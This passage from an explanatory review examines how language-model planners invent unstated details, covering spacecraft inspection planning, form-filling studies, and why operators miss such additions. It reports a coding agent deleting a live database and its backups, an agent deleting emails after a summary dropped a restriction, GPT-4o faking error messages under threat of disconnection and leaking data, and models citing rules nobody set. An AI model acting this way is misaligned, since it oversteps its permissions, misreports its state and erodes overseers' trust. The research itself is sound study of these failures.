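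The researchers tested it on inspection in low Earth orbit, where one spacecraft (the servicer) flies close to another (the target) to look at it. Engineers now turn the purpose of such a mission into a safe flight path by hand, which takes a lot of expertise. A command to approach, stay a while and withdraw leaves out how long the approach should take and how far out the withdrawal should end, and the servicer can't fly without both.

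### A form that accepts a blank

The form that a planner has to fill in can cause it to invent details. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, gave 13 models a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply, and asked how people had reacted. GPT-5.5 made up a reaction in 1 of 40 attempts when it could answer in prose, and in all 40 when it had to fill in a form with a required field for the public's mood. It never did so when the form also offered "insufficient evidence" as an answer.

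That option helped only some models. Nine open models with up to 26 billion parameters still invented an answer in 60% to 100% of attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 90%. Usman's questions were unusually hard in one respect, because a blank was the only honest answer, whereas most of the operator's words in a spacecraft command belong somewhere on the form.

OrbitTAMP's form has fields for the operator's priorities, any extra restrictions, the total time, the sequence of manoeuvres, how long each one lasts, and the region where each one ends. The model can leave any field unspecified. Its instructions are to extract only stated intent, keep the phases in the order given, and add none between them.

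### How software fills the blanks

The software that completes the form works from a graph of five regions around the target. One region surrounds the target, two are 100 to 250 metres ahead of it, and two are the same distance behind. In one region of each pair, the servicer loops around the target's line of flight, and in the other it stays almost on that line. Thirteen kinds of manoeuvre connect the regions, each with a permitted range of durations. The graph allows 466 routes of two or three phases. With five possible durations for each phase, there are 49,350 possible plans.

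The software keeps only the plans that agree with every field the language model filled in. For each one, a small trained model estimates fuel use, flight time, observation quality, safety margin and the chance that the next program will find a workable path. The software drops any plan with less than a 50% chance and ranks the others by the operator's first priority. If two plans differ by less than a set margin, such as 1 cm/s of fuel use (which engineers measure as total change in velocity), the software ranks them by the second priority.

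Next, the software picks a point in each region for the servicer to aim at. If the operator has given part of a position, the software keeps that part and works out only the missing coordinates. Finally, a trajectory optimiser calculates the flight. It minimises the total change in velocity,

‖u₁‖ + ‖u₂‖ + … + ‖uₙ‖

where each *u* is one firing of the thrusters. The path must obey the laws of orbital motion and pass through the chosen regions. It must also satisfy a safety rule: if the servicer loses control after any firing, it must be able to drift for a full orbit without entering the keep-out zone, a sphere around the target.

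### One command, from order to flight

In the researchers' example, the operator tells the servicer to drift towards the target, spend one orbit in the region near it, and then withdraw ahead of it. Saving fuel matters more than good observation, and the operation must finish within five orbits. The servicer starts about 156 metres behind the target.

| Field | What the language model wrote | Completed mission |
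|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Fuel, then observation | Unchanged |
| Total time | At most 5 orbits, minimum blank | 5.0 orbits |
| Manoeuvres | Slow drift, hold position, retreat ahead | Unchanged |
| Durations, in orbits | Blank, 1.0, blank | 2.5, 1.0, 1.5 |
| Region at the end of each phase | Blank, near the target, ahead on the line of flight | Near the target, then unchanged |
| Extra restrictions | None (default) | None |
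| Keep-out radius | Not the model's to set | 30 metres (default) |

The two missing durations had little room to vary. The graph allows a drift of 2 to 4 orbits and a retreat of 1.5 to 4. The middle phase takes one orbit, which leaves at most four for the other two combined. Of the durations the software considers, only a drift of 2 or 2.5 orbits with a retreat of 1.5 fits. The software chose the longer drift, presumably because a slower approach uses less fuel. The blank region had only one possible value, because a single manoeuvre leads from the servicer's starting region to the one around the target.

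The optimiser then adjusted the path within these regions. It tightened the loop around the target's line of flight from the software's suggested distance of about 50 metres to about 31 metres, and moved the end of the flight from 175 metres ahead to 100 metres ahead, at the near edge of the region.

### Defaults the operator can see

The operator never mentioned the 2.5 orbits, so they are an addition by the definitions used for the two drones at the gate. They are also a warranted inference, because the graph, the five-orbit limit and the preference for fuel all support them. The operator can see this by comparing the partial specification with the completed one.

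The designers set the 30-metre keep-out radius in advance as a standing rule, and the researchers' record of the mission labels it as a default. Because saving fuel was the first priority, the optimiser brought the servicer to about a metre outside the zone, so the radius, which the operator never mentioned, largely determined how close the two spacecraft came. An operator who wanted more distance would know which number to change.

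Other defaults are harder to see. The operator asked for good observation, which the software scores by distance alone:

score = max(0, 1 − |distance − (r + 25)| / 25)

Here *r* is the keep-out radius, and all distances are in metres. With a 30-metre radius, the score is highest at 55 metres from the target and falls to zero at 30 and 80. Sunlight and the side of the target that the servicer can see don't affect the score. The definition is public and the same for every command, but the table that traces the example mission omits it.

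The model also had to interpret the operator's word "withdraw", which could fit either of the two regions, out of five, that are ahead of the target. It chose the one on the line of flight, which matches a manoeuvre that the vocabulary calls a retreat. If the operator had meant the other region, the model would have misread the command, and leaving unstated parts blank wouldn't prevent that.

### Commands written from the answers

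To test whether a model leaves the right fields blank, researchers need to know which fields those are. That is hard to establish from a free-form command, since two engineers might disagree about whether "drift" implies a slow approach. The Stanford team therefore generated a partial specification first, blanks included, and then used templates to turn it into a command. They did not use a language model for either step, because its habits could then have shaped both the test and the performance on it.

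The researchers used three sets of 100 commands. They developed the model's instructions on the first set, then froze them. The second set contains new missions in the same formal, natural and concise styles. The third also contains new missions, but in a new clipped style like radio traffic. One such command reads "Circumnavigate target, near-field", followed by a priority. The manoeuvres and their meanings stay the same, so any drop in performance comes mainly from the wording.

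The researchers also wrote a parser that uses no language model and looks for known words and patterns. Its results show how much the radio style matters. The table gives the percentage of commands for which each parser filled in every stated field correctly and left every other field blank.

| Parser | Development commands | New missions, same styles | New missions, radio style |
|---|---|---|---|
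| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 75 | 78 | 70 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 70 | 70 | 71 |
| Fixed rules | 92 | 92 | 57 |

The fixed rules beat both small models until the phrasing changed. GPT-5.6 Terra, the only frontier model in this comparison, did equally well on all three sets.

The results with the fixed rules also show that a planner can complete the wrong mission without any visible problem. Of the 100 radio commands that went through these rules, the full system produced a workable trajectory for 85, but only 60 of those flights did what the operator had asked. The other 25 met the safety rules and would have looked normal to anyone who checked only that the optimiser had finished.

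### How often models filled a field that should have been blank

The researchers don't count these errors separately, but the precision and recall of the fields that each model filled in narrow down the answer.

GPT-5.6 Terra's precision was between 98.0% and 99.5%, so it invented at most 2% of its entries. Some of its errors were probably wrong values for things the operator had said. The small models made more errors, with 8% to 9% of Qwen's entries wrong and 10% to 12% of Ministral's.

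The two scores together also give a lower limit on the share of entries that should have been blank. Recall divided by precision is the ratio of fields the model filled to fields in the reference. On the radio commands, Ministral's ratio was 94.5 ÷ 90.1, or 1.05, so it filled about 5% more fields than the commands supported. Between roughly 5% and 10% of its entries must therefore have been in fields that should have stayed blank. This assumes that the researchers pooled the scores over all commands. If they averaged them by command, the figures are only approximate. Qwen's ratio was 0.90. Its main problem with terse commands was leaving out things the operator had said.

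An invented entry is hard to remove later because the software that completes the mission keeps every field the language model filled, whether the operator specified the value or the model invented it. The one exception is a manoeuvre that can't reach the region named in the command, which the software resets to blank while keeping the region.

Before the software accepts a partial specification, a program checks that it has the right structure, uses only known terms and has consistent time limits. For three simple patterns of movement, such as an approach followed by a departure, the program also compares the specification with the command. If it finds errors, it sends the model a list of them and asks for a corrected specification that leaves out any unstated intent.

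With up to two such corrections, Qwen's exact recovery on the development commands rose from 75% to 88%. Allowing up to five made no further difference. The remaining errors were mostly valid forms with the wrong meaning, which the checker can't detect. For example, if Qwen added a limit of four orbits to a command that had none, the form would pass.

Asking Qwen for several independent answers didn't help much either. With five attempts instead of three, the correct specification appeared among the candidates more often, but Qwen was no better at picking it.

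### Filling in everything at once

The researchers also compared OrbitTAMP with two planners in which GPT-5.6 Terra completed the whole mission itself. One received only the command and the physical situation, and had to propose durations and positions as numbers. It rarely produced what the operator had asked for, but the researchers counted it as a failure whenever it reached its limit of 3,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model writes). This happened on 45, 44 and 69 commands in the three sets of 100. A higher limit might have narrowed the gap with OrbitTAMP.

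The other planner received the same form and graph as OrbitTAMP but had to fill in every field. It recovered the operator's intent much more often than the first planner did, which suggests that much of OrbitTAMP's advantage comes from the form and the graph. When this planner and OrbitTAMP both satisfied the order, OrbitTAMP's flight matched the operator's priorities more often. A language model can't easily calculate how much fuel half an orbit saves, so its durations were plausible guesses, while OrbitTAMP compared estimates for every permitted plan.

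A test of a simpler task shows the same dependence on background information. In *Semantic Constraint Synthesis for Adaptive Trajectory Optimization via Large Language Models* (2026), Brosius, Takubo and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to add a restriction to an existing trajectory program, such as staying within 30 metres of the target for part of the flight. The model succeeded in 0% to 5% of attempts, depending on the restriction, when it had the program but no mathematical description of the problem, and in 95% to 98% when it had the description.

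In the Stanford group's earlier paper, *Intent-aligned Autonomous Spacecraft Guidance via Reasoning Models*, Takubo and D'Amico (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to choose a sequence of manoeuvres and a total time from the operator's priorities, and to give its reason in one sentence. All its sequences were possible to fly. In 500 test scenarios, the resulting flight was the best of four on both of the operator's top priorities 18.0% of the time. This was only a little better than picking at random from the possible sequences, which achieved this 13.0% of the time. In OrbitTAMP, where the trained estimator makes this choice, its plan beat about 96% of randomly chosen plans on average. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but they support giving the choice to software that can estimate the consequences.

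### A model that writes the restrictions

Another system from Stanford gives the language model more freedom. In *PLUTO* (Brosius, Takubo and colleagues, 2026), an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 writes new mathematical constraints and passes them to an optimiser. One order asks the servicer to pass within 5 metres of a point 30 metres above the target, a third of the way through the flight, without any single manoeuvre using more than 2 mm/s. The researchers tested 50 such orders and compared the agent's constraints with their own, counting any unintended extra as a mismatch. The constraints matched in 45 cases, and 47 of the flights met every requirement in the order.

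The second test alone would miss most invented restrictions. It checks only what the operator asked for, so a flight that also obeys an extra limit can still pass, just as a colouring that respects an invented friendship still satisfies the real ones. The flight would just be slower or more expensive than necessary. Comparing the formulas can expose the extra limit, but only if someone has already written the correct version.

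As the researchers describe them, none of the five mismatches was an invented restriction. In one, the agent read "corridor" as a cylinder where the researchers had meant flat boundaries, but the flight still met the order. In two others, the order told the servicer to stay on either side of a plane. The researchers had expected the agent to choose a side, which makes the problem easier to solve. The flights failed because the agent tried to keep both sides available instead.

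These orders stated most of what they required, so the agent had less reason to invent details than it would with a short command. Brosius and colleagues plot each restriction alongside the flight for the operator, because a flight can satisfy a restriction that misrepresents the order.

### Templates, a fixed vocabulary and a simulator

OrbitTAMP's 98% applies to commands that the system can express. Every test command came from a template and asked for manoeuvres in the graph, so each piece of information was clearly either stated or missing. Operators often imply information instead. When an operator says "Have a quick look", they imply something about time, but it isn't obvious whether the system should fill the time field or leave it blank.

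The fixed vocabulary rules out many inventions, as closed command lists do for drones, because the model can't name a manoeuvre or region that doesn't exist. But the researchers didn't test requests outside the vocabulary, such as photographing a damaged panel in sunlight. A model might leave out such a request, reject the command or choose the nearest available manoeuvre, much as a household planner turned on the shower when it couldn't find a washing machine. The parser is allowed to reject a command, but the test gives little evidence of whether it would do so when it should.

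All the flights were simulated, around a target in a single orbit about 360 kilometres up. The optimiser planned each flight in advance, without errors in measuring the servicer's position. *Semantic Trajectory Generation for Goal-Oriented Spacecraft Rendezvous* reports tests of a related system on a free-flying robot as well as in simulated spacecraft operations, with more than 90% of trajectories matching the behaviour described in the commands.

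The OrbitTAMP researchers plan to add replanning during flight, where the record of what the operator left blank could be especially useful. If the servicer in the example had to finish half an orbit early, a replanner could shorten the approach from 2.5 orbits to 2. It would have to keep the one orbit near the target, because the partial specification shows that the operator chose that duration but not the length of the approach.

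## How an invented addition differs from a misreading

OrbitTAMP records which parts of a mission the operator chose. Most planners don't, so anyone who finds a strange entry in a plan has to work out where it came from. If the planner misread a word, the operator can use a clearer one, but if the planner invented the entry, there may be no word to change.

### Tracing an entry to its source

Three questions, asked in this order, sort most entries:

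1. Does the order mention it? If so, the planner has either understood those words or misread them.
2. If not, does the scene or a standing rule support it? A mention isn't enough. The scene or rule has to give a reason for the entry.
3. If nothing supports it, does the stated goal need it? If the goal can't be reached without it, like the army's river crossing, the order supports the entry without stating it. Sometimes the goal needs a value but not this particular one, like the twenty minutes of watching a gate. And sometimes it needs nothing of the kind, like the ten-minute limit.

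Parts of a single entry can come from different sources. Ji and colleagues based their test of coding agents on a model from NIST, the US standards agency, in which permission for a request depends on who makes it, the action, the object and the environment. They describe a 2026 incident in which an agent working on a test copy of the systems of PocketOS, which provides software to car-rental businesses, deleted the live database and its backups. Even if the agent had grounds for deleting something, it had none for doing so in the live environment.

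The table applies the questions to one result from each of the earlier cases.

| Order or task | Entry | Support in the order, scene or rules | Does the goal need it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the washing machine | The shower is on | The home has a shower, but no reason to run it | No | Invented goal |
| Colour a graph | Vertices 6 and 7 must differ | None; the list of edges is complete without this one | No | Invented constraint |
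| Find mentorship badges | Search for any badge | The order mentions badges, but only one kind | It needs a narrower search | Misreading |
| Fly a drone 100 metres north | The drone has flown north | None; the aircraft was still climbing | It needs the real position | Invented fact |
| Run a shop | Customers pay into a certain account | None | It needs an account, but not this one | Invented fact in a real gap |
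| Approach, stay one orbit, withdraw | The approach takes 2.5 orbits | The time limit, the fuel priority and the permitted durations | Yes | Warranted inference |

The shower is the hardest case to classify. The plan alone can't rule out that the planner misread the order by taking "washing machine" to mean anything that washes. But the same models also replaced a missing cat with a pair of trousers, and "cat" can't be read to mean trousers.

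A planner may also cite a rule that nobody set, as o3-mini did with its rule of equal prices at every restaurant. A rule passes the test only if someone responsible for the task set it.

### Four points of comparison

Inventions that fill a real gap behave differently from those that fill none, so they have separate columns here.

| | Misreading | Invention in a real gap | Invention where there was no gap |
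|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone point to a source? | Yes, the words or the part of the scene that the planner got wrong | Only to the place where a value was missing | No |
| Does rewording the order remove it? | Usually | Only if the new wording supplies the value | Only if the operator thinks to rule it out |
| Does it repeat? | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Would a clarifying question have arisen? | Only if the planner saw a second meaning | Yes | No |

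The colouring puzzles give the best evidence on rewording. Models invented edges in both of Heyman and Zylberberg's wordings, although the wording changed how often they failed. In the coding tests, naming the target exactly prevented most of the wrong choices, but it did so by supplying missing information, so it is weak evidence about wording itself. An operator can fix a misreading of "vehicles" by writing "cars and lorries" instead. To stop a model from adding the ten-minute limit, the operator would have to write "no time limit", which few people would think to do.

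Whether an error repeats across attempts is a poor guide to whether it is an invention or a misreading. Inventions can persist, as when the colouring models kept inventing the same edge and o3-mini kept returning to its restaurant rule. A misreading can come and go if a word has two plausible meanings and the model sometimes picks one and sometimes the other.

A question usually arises only when the order leaves a gap. A coding agent with a vague target has an obvious question to ask, but someone solving a colouring puzzle has no reason to ask whether George and Heather are friends. Telling a planner to ask when it is unsure should therefore help with missing values but do little to prevent additions like that friendship.

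### Older names for similar errors

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) makes a similar distinction for automatic summaries. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the document. In the paper's example, two systems combined terms from an article into the false descriptions "Former London mayoral candidate" and "Former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds something that isn't in the document.

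The colouring errors show that these categories don't exactly match misreading and invention. An invented edge between vertices 6 and 7 uses only material from the prompt, because both vertices are in the puzzle. GPT-4 made similar errors when it checked finished colourings in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024). It typically claimed a nonexistent edge between two vertices of the same colour, but it never made up a vertex. All these edges would count as intrinsic, although the prompt contained no statement about those pairs of vertices for the model to misrepresent.

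A summary also differs from a plan in that it should contain only what the document supports, whereas a plan has to go further. Even so, not every word of a correct summary can be traced to the document. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a system that correctly mentioned three fugitives, although the number "three" appeared nowhere in the article. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that a true fact from outside the document may improve a summary. A correct guess about when a gate closes doesn't improve a plan in the same way, because the operator can't tell it from a wrong one.

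Hao, Yu and You (2025), in *Beyond Facts*, compare a model's answer with the request instead of with a document. They break the request into short requirements and call it an intent hallucination when the model works from a different set. The model may omit a requirement, as GPT-4o did when it was asked for explorers from Spain and offered Magellan, who was born in Portugal. Or it may "misinterpret" the request, which they define as responding to parts of the request that the model invented. Their term "misinterpret" therefore covers both misreadings and inventions.

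Their tests of misinterpretation all leave out something the task needs. A request might ask how three articles relate but supply only two. The ideal reply asks for the third or declines. Seven models from 2024 or earlier gave a faultless reply in 4% to 29% of cases, depending on the model and task. Some changed the task into one they could do, rather like the robot with the shower. When asked to judge how well a response answered a question, they judged how well it summarised the article. Others wrote the missing article themselves. A few of these said that it was hypothetical, which makes their invention an assumption in the army's sense, since the reader knows about it.

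Hao and colleagues score an answer like this:

score = 10 × (weight of the requirements met ÷ weight of all the requirements)

The formula would miss many inventions in plans. Suppose the drone order contains two requirements, to check the north gate and to report vehicles. A plan that meets both and also stops after ten minutes scores 10 out of 10, because the sum has no term for a restriction that the operator didn't set.

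In neuropsychology, confabulation often follows brain damage, and the person doesn't mean to deceive anyone. Claudius's conversation with Sarah closely matches this description, while the colouring models are a poor match because they had nothing to misremember. We also can't tell from a model's text whether there was any intent to deceive.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use the word more narrowly, for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. Arbitrary claims change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, a number that determines the model's random choices. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a different one. The definition excludes consistent errors learned from training data, lies told in pursuit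 of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues consider it unhelpful to call all of these hallucinations, since they have different causes.

By this definition, the restaurant rule is not a confabulation, because it appeared every time. The edge between 6 and 7 probably isn't one either. The definition also covers only claims that can be wrong, which excludes a ten-minute limit because it is a decision. In a University of Oxford announcement (2024), Farquhar warned that failures are most dangerous when a system is confident and systematic, which fits the repeated edge better than the sotorasib answers.

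### When a planner ought to add something

A sceptic can accept the table and still object that the distinction is one of degree. Every planner has to add things, operators are glad when it does, and the support for an addition can range from weak to strong.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) offers evidence for this objection. It tests models on 205 scenarios built around simple requests to a phone assistant, each with unstated requirements that the user would expect the assistant to meet. For example, a user who says "Delete old documents to free up space" doesn't mean files that have no backup. The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios and met 72.7% of the individual requirements on average. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of the scenarios, while its successor, GPT-5.1, passed 20.5%.

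These rates don't estimate how often assistants fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. But they show that a planner can fail badly by adding too little.

However, the requirements mostly pass the tracing test. Two reviewers checked that an agent could discover each one by looking around. In one scenario, the user wants to share a colleague's earphones, one each, to hear a podcast. The phone's settings show that mono sound is off, so each listener would get only half of a stereo recording. The order and the scene together justify turning mono on. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter studied 156 partly successful attempts and found that agents had often acted without looking at the calendar or the current settings, or had switched on a feature without the other settings it depended on. Those agents needed to read the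 scene more carefully, which would also have made them less likely to invent things.

The scoring has two weaknesses as a guide for planners. Agents could not ask the user anything, so they could settle a real doubt only by guessing well. And the criteria check for specific conditions, so an agent could change a setting for no reason without penalty unless a criterion forbade it.

The earphones example also includes a case where the sceptic is right. The phone's sound balance was set well to the right, and a criterion requires the agent to centre it. A person might have chosen the old setting because of weak hearing in one ear, but the order doesn't say whether to restore it after the podcast, and the old setting is only a hint. Reasonable people could disagree about whether restoring it is supported, and no test will clearly settle the question.

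Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, go further and tell a model to write constraints that the user never gave. They want to prevent an agent from pursuing its target so hard that it causes harm. Before the agent acts, the model must list three to five safety constraints for the task, such as not deleting protected files, and the system adds them to the user's instruction. The system then generates several candidate actions, combines and alters them, and picks one that is both safe and effective. If every candidate breaks a constraint, it stops.

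In simulated tasks, this cut the rate of unsafe behaviour from 31.69% to 6.99% for GPT-3.5 and from 33.10% to 6.29% for a large Llama model. Helpfulness scores stayed about the same. The size of the gain is uncertain, because Wan and colleagues elsewhere give 2.08% for the same GPT-3.5 set-up. Still, constraints that no user stated evidently made these agents safer.

Many of these constraints have a source in the scene. If a file is marked as protected, for example, a rule against deleting it follows. But the model has to produce at least three constraints for every task, even a harmless one, and a similar compulsory field made models invent public reactions in Usman's experiment. If the model wrote that the agent may delete no more than ten files when the user wanted to clear out fifty, the system would reject every adequate plan and stop, just as one extra edge in a colouring model makes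 a solvable puzzle appear impossible. Wan and colleagues measured safety and helpfulness but did not check whether each constraint had grounds. The constraints are also attached to the instruction without any mark of who wrote them.

So support comes in degrees, and a planner that added nothing unsupported would sometimes be useless. Weakly supported additions are less of a problem if the planner records its grounds for each one, because the operator can then judge those grounds. The operator can't do this if an addition looks like part of the order.

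### Restrictions that a summary left out

An agent sometimes loses a prohibition and so appears to have invented a permission. Over a long task, the conversation can outgrow what the model can take in at once. Many systems then compact it by having a model write a summary and continuing from that.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent running on an open OpenAI model to suggest emails to delete, and told it not to act until they said so. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it received a message to continue that did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The compaction summary had dropped the restriction in 28 of those 30. The summary kept the restriction in 25 sessions overall, and the agent deleted emails in two of them.

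To find the cause, someone has to trace the deletions back to the operator's words. Anyone who stops at the summary will find no restriction and may even find an order to delete. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary dropped an instruction and also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails.

Across a wider set of tests, the summaries kept only 17% of the restrictions that the researchers had planted in long conversations. No method kept more than 28.6% of 126 restrictions from real software projects. Repeating these restrictions helps because they have a source. When the message after compaction restated the restriction on emails, sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. A small model that read only the user's messages and kept a separate list of restrictions preserved over 90% of them in three of the settings. Neither remedy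 would work on an invented restriction, because the operator has no original statement to repeat.

### Excuses for rules that conflict

Agents can also make up an obstacle to explain why they aren't doing what a user wants. Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, call this constraint-evasive fabrication. The researchers, at J.P. Morgan, first noticed it when a user threatened a GPT-4o banking assistant with disconnection. It replied with realistic software error messages, though no error had occurred. When the user offered a one-time password, the assistant went back to normal.

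In later experiments, the researchers gave GPT-4o rules that no honest answer could satisfy. For example, a billing assistant had to help with bills but could not open them. Over successive levels of pressure, the researchers removed its honest options. They first forbade it to reveal data, then to step out of its role, and later to blame bank policy. In 360 turns at the lowest four levels, GPT-4o invented no obstacles. Instead, it leaked data 62 times and broke character 26 times.

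After the data was removed and the assistant was forbidden to step out of its role, it said that a hand-off between the customer records and a billing module was taking longer than expected. Its instructions had described only a screen with a loading symbol. Such inventions appeared in six of eight 60-turn sessions, in one to 30 turns of each of those six.

By the tracing test, the billing module is an invented fact, but its cause differs from that of the other inventions. The shop agent had a missing account name to fill in. Here the rules had already settled too much, and a clearer request from the customer would not have helped. Supplying the facts didn't reliably help either. When the researchers gave the assistant the customer's real balance at turn 5, before it had made anything up, it used the figure. When they did so at turn 15, after three turns of excuses, it ignored the balance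 and continued with its story. They tried each condition only once.

Rodríguez and colleagues call the behaviour strategic because each invention excuses the agent. Strategy is hard to establish from text, as they partly concede. Their set-up also encouraged the excuses, because each level added to the one before. By the time the excuses began, the instructions had already permitted plausible explanations and hinted at this kind of answer. All the evidence comes from one model, GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken.

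The results for different departments suggest a remedy. The researchers put the same pressure on five kinds of bank assistant, and four made up obstacles at the level where the excuses began. The fifth worked in compliance, and its formal manner let it reply instead that a matter was under review or that it was not authorised to comment.

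## Why operators often fail to notice

The tracing questions help only someone who already suspects an entry, and operators often have no reason to suspect one, for several separate reasons. Experiments with people support some of these reasons, though few of those experiments included an invented addition. The other reasons rest on argument alone.

### The addition looks sensible

The limits and targets that a language model invents are usually ones a competent person might have chosen. Ten minutes is a reasonable time to watch a gate. If the planner had written ten seconds, the operator would probably have noticed.

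He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, measured how readily people accept plausible plans. They gave 248 people step-by-step plans from GPT-3.5 for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, booking a repair and setting an alarm. Three plans were correct and three were flawed. About half of the participants could edit the plans, and everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result. Among those who could not edit, trust hardly depended on whether the plan was right. Between 79% and 97% of them trusted a flawed plan, depending on the task and the group, and between 81% and 97% trusted a correct one.

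Editing slightly improved one flawed plan but made all three correct plans worse on average, and participants who could edit were still mostly wrong about whether to trust a flawed plan.

The flaws in the study's plans were not inventions. In the currency plan, for instance, one step contained both a purchase and a sale, but the agent could carry out only one action per step. A participant who had forgotten that rule from the tutorial would have seen nothing odd. The study therefore shows that people approve plans that read well, but it does not measure how many inventions they would miss. Refining a plan may make the problem worse. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, a preliminary study from 2025, found signs that people trust a plan more after the model has refined it, but do not get better at telling good plans from bad.

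### Nothing in the order contradicts it

Operators usually check a plan by going through the order and confirming that the plan covers each item. This check misses invented entries because they don't correspond to anything in the order. To find them, the operator would have to go through the plan instead and trace each entry to its source.

A series of small studies shows how easily people miss such entries. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched employees of a large technology company use a web-browsing agent, with 12 people in each study. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets, and ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six runs the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and three people noticed. The agent also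 assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Two people noticed that, one because the software brought it up and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

In the next study, people judged finished answers using different summaries. They recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to the evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

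The last study tested an interface built around the list, which the researchers had written by hand. People judged about as many answers correctly with it (37 of 48) as with the ordinary log (35 of 48). They found errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But those who wrongly accepted an answer were more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale against 3.6. The researchers suspect that they may have been reassured by the green ticks beside the requirements, including ticks that were there only because the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met.

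### An invented restriction leaves nothing to see

A person can observe an action that a planner adds, but an invented restriction only removes actions. Drones that leave the gate because of an invented ten-minute limit look the same as drones that have finished. To notice the error, the operator would have to know what the drones would have seen if they had stayed.

No experiment seems to have directly tested why operators miss invented details. The nearest evidence comes from research on automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking. Psychologists distinguish errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which a person follows the aid's wrong advice despite contradicting information.

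The classic experiment is by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?* According to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. The students who had only their instruments did better than those with the aid. *Automation*, a summary of the same line of research, attributes the errors of omission to the aid, because people without it caught events that people with it missed. The aid did modestly improve performance when it worked correctly.

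Automation bias also affected experienced operators and two-person crews. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots and found that they sometimes "remembered" expected cues that had not appeared. Pilots who felt personally accountable for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors. In another study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews made errors of omission and commission as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not omission.

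The inventions at the industrial site could lead to both kinds of error. An operator who reads "no vehicles" and doesn't learn of the lorry that came two minutes later has made an error of omission. One who sends a guard after the baker's van because of the invented closing time has made an error of commission, if something else, such as the van's markings, showed that it was harmless. The students in the simulator could have found each missed event on their other instruments, but an operator whose drones have gone home may have no other view of the gate.

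### Readback repeats only the operator's words

Readback is meant to catch transmission errors. If a pilot hears "three thousand" and repeats "two thousand", the controller can correct it at once. This works because only the words can go wrong in transmission, and the pilot repeats them.

Reading an order back can miss errors that a planner makes after receiving the words correctly. Suppose the planner repeats "Check the north gate and report vehicles" perfectly and the operator confirms. If the planner has added a ten-minute limit to the specification, the readback won't reveal it, because the limit was never in the order. Readback can also miss a misreading, because a planner that takes "vehicles" to mean its own drones will repeat the same word. This follows from how the procedure works and needs no experiment. Readback is still useful for spoken orders, where the software may mishear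 a number.

Sherman's answer told Grant what Sherman had added to the order, which a readback does not do. A planner could do the same by sending back its specification, but the operator would then have to read it.

### One sentence comes back as pages

Operators can have a lot to read. In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models plan missions for groups of machines such as trucks, cranes and robotic arms. The models turned each mission, written in ordinary language, into an average of 4 to 30 tasks and 8 to 37 formulas, depending on the mission.

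People do badly with far less. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people to check rules written in signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true and when. Some were volunteers from the general public and others were researchers who work with such notations. The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each participant saw 30 cases, each with a starting position and a set of rules, and had to choose one of three answers:

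- every plan that obeys the rules wins the game
- no plan can obey the rules
- some plans obey the rules and still lose

Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing evenly among the three answers would have given about 33%. The rules were only 17 to 49 symbols long. Participants did no better when the rules were in English or drawn as a decision tree, though they preferred the English.

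Participants usually judged sound rules correctly, but they also usually approved rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that they looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. The 13 people who knew formal notations well scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called such specifications easy for people to interpret, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

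Participants in the game only had to catch invented restrictions that made winning impossible, such as an extra edge in a colouring puzzle. A restriction that merely slowed the win would have left the rules valid, so a participant who overlooked it would still have scored full marks, whereas operators have to find both kinds.

### Reading takes attention away from the scene

Time spent on the planner's text leaves operators less time to watch events. Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, measured this effect with an eye tracker. The participants were ten employees of CAE, a company that makes simulators, and none had military experience. They had to protect a secure site in a simulation, and could send a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle to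 deal with intruders, attacks, hazards and false alarms.

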